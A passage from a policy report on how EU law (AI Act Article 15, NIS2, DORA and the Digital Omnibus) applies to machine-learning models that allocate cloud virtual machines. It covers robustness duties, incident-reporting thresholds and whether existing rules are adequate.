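Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems that do count as high-risk. Such a system has to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or its surroundings. Its provider may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't require the provider to prove that a backup can handle the full load, although Waymo's arrangements for human help failed to handle theirs.

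Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The misleading requests in the Azure exercise would fit the last of these.

A latency attack fits less neatly because the model's answer may be correct. But the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a pedestrian detector that responds two seconds late doesn't achieve it. The general wording therefore seems to cover latency attacks, though a provider that works only from the list could miss them because they aren't on it.

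Companies will have to wait for technical standards on most of this. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on providers' quality management, came out in October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month, reports that the rest were still in development. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

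The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the EU fixed this date without linking it to the missing standards. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could plausibly argue that retraining the same decision trees on newer data leaves the design unchanged. If so, an old system might stay exempt for years.

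Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, to the same category, so any requirements for how a warehouse robot handles late or missing commands will have to come mainly from machinery law.

### NIS2 and DORA

Two other EU laws already apply to cloud outages, whatever their cause. NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that each member state turns into national law, covers cloud and datacenter providers directly. DORA, a regulation that has applied since January 2025, sets digital resilience rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It also lets EU supervisors oversee the technology companies those firms depend on most. In November 2025 they designated 19 such companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

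| | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Cloud providers must manage risks to their services, including through backups, disaster recovery and supplier checks | Financial firms must have enough capacity for peak loads, test their continuity plans and be able to leave a provider |
| Effect on a cloud provider | Direct legal duties and national supervision | Contract terms for financial customers and, if designated, EU oversight |
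| First report of a serious incident | The provider warns the authorities within 24 hours | The financial firm notifies its regulator within 24 hours at most |
| Maximum penalty | For the most important providers, at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | For a designated provider that doesn't cooperate with oversight, daily payments of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover |

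NIS2 covers any event that compromises the availability of a service, so it covers a disruption caused by a bad forecast as well as one caused by an attack or a flood. However, the EU's 2024 rules on which cloud incidents are serious enough to report are best suited to large outages. A provider must report an incident if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller.

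Suppose a provider has 400,000 EU users and a faulty allocation model overloads 100 hosts, each serving 40 of them. That affects 4,000 users, or 1% of the total, which is below the 5% threshold even if their VMs are unusable all day. Other thresholds, such as a large financial loss or a death, could still require a report. But if nobody can link a death to a slow VM, the authorities may never learn of the incident.

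DORA gives banks more influence over their providers than NIS2 gives hospitals. A bank's contract for an important service must include performance targets and rights to inspect and audit the provider. A hospital covered by NIS2 must consider the risks from its suppliers, but the directive doesn't guarantee it a right to audit them. Both laws allow providers to oversubscribe their hosts, and neither specifically requires them to disclose this.

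### Do existing rules already cover allocation models?

Cloud providers can make a good case that existing rules are adequate for machine learning. NIS2 and DORA regulate whether the service stays up, which is the outcome that matters, and they apply equally to a neural network and a fixed rule. A law aimed only at machine learning would have missed AWS's October 2025 outage, which involved conventional automation. A scheduler that assumes every customer uses half of their allocation can overload a host as badly as a learned model can.

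The AI Act's high-risk duties would also fit poorly. They include human oversight, but no one could review every placement in a large cloud. A provider that had to document every change as a possible safety issue might update its model less often, leaving customers with worse forecasts. Providers already have strong reasons to avoid outages, which lead to penalties and lost business.

One argument against relying on existing rules is that supervisors can ask about backups and recovery plans without learning that one model places VMs across a provider's whole fleet, or how that model behaves when a customer tries to mislead it. Microsoft voluntarily attacked its own allocation service and discussed the results publicly, but neither NIS2 nor DORA specifically requires other providers to do the same. Providers also have less incentive to address a fault that slows a few thousand customers than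 one that makes the news, because each customer sees only a slow VM and may blame its own software.

A cloud provider and its customer can each meet their obligations and still leave a safety risk that neither takes responsibility for. For example, a hospital may run a system that patients' lives depend on without knowing that the VM's host is oversubscribed, and the provider may not know what the hospital uses the VM for.

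The second argument is more convincing about what supervisors examine, though it doesn't show that allocators belong in the AI Act's high-risk category. Supervisors could use NIS2 and DORA to fill much of the gap by asking large providers for a short safety case for their allocators. The safety case would have to show how far a wrong forecast can overload a host, how long the fallback lasts before capacity runs out, and whether customers with critical services can buy capacity that the provider never oversubscribes. A hospital could ask for the same assurance in its next contract if it is a large enough customer to get an answer.
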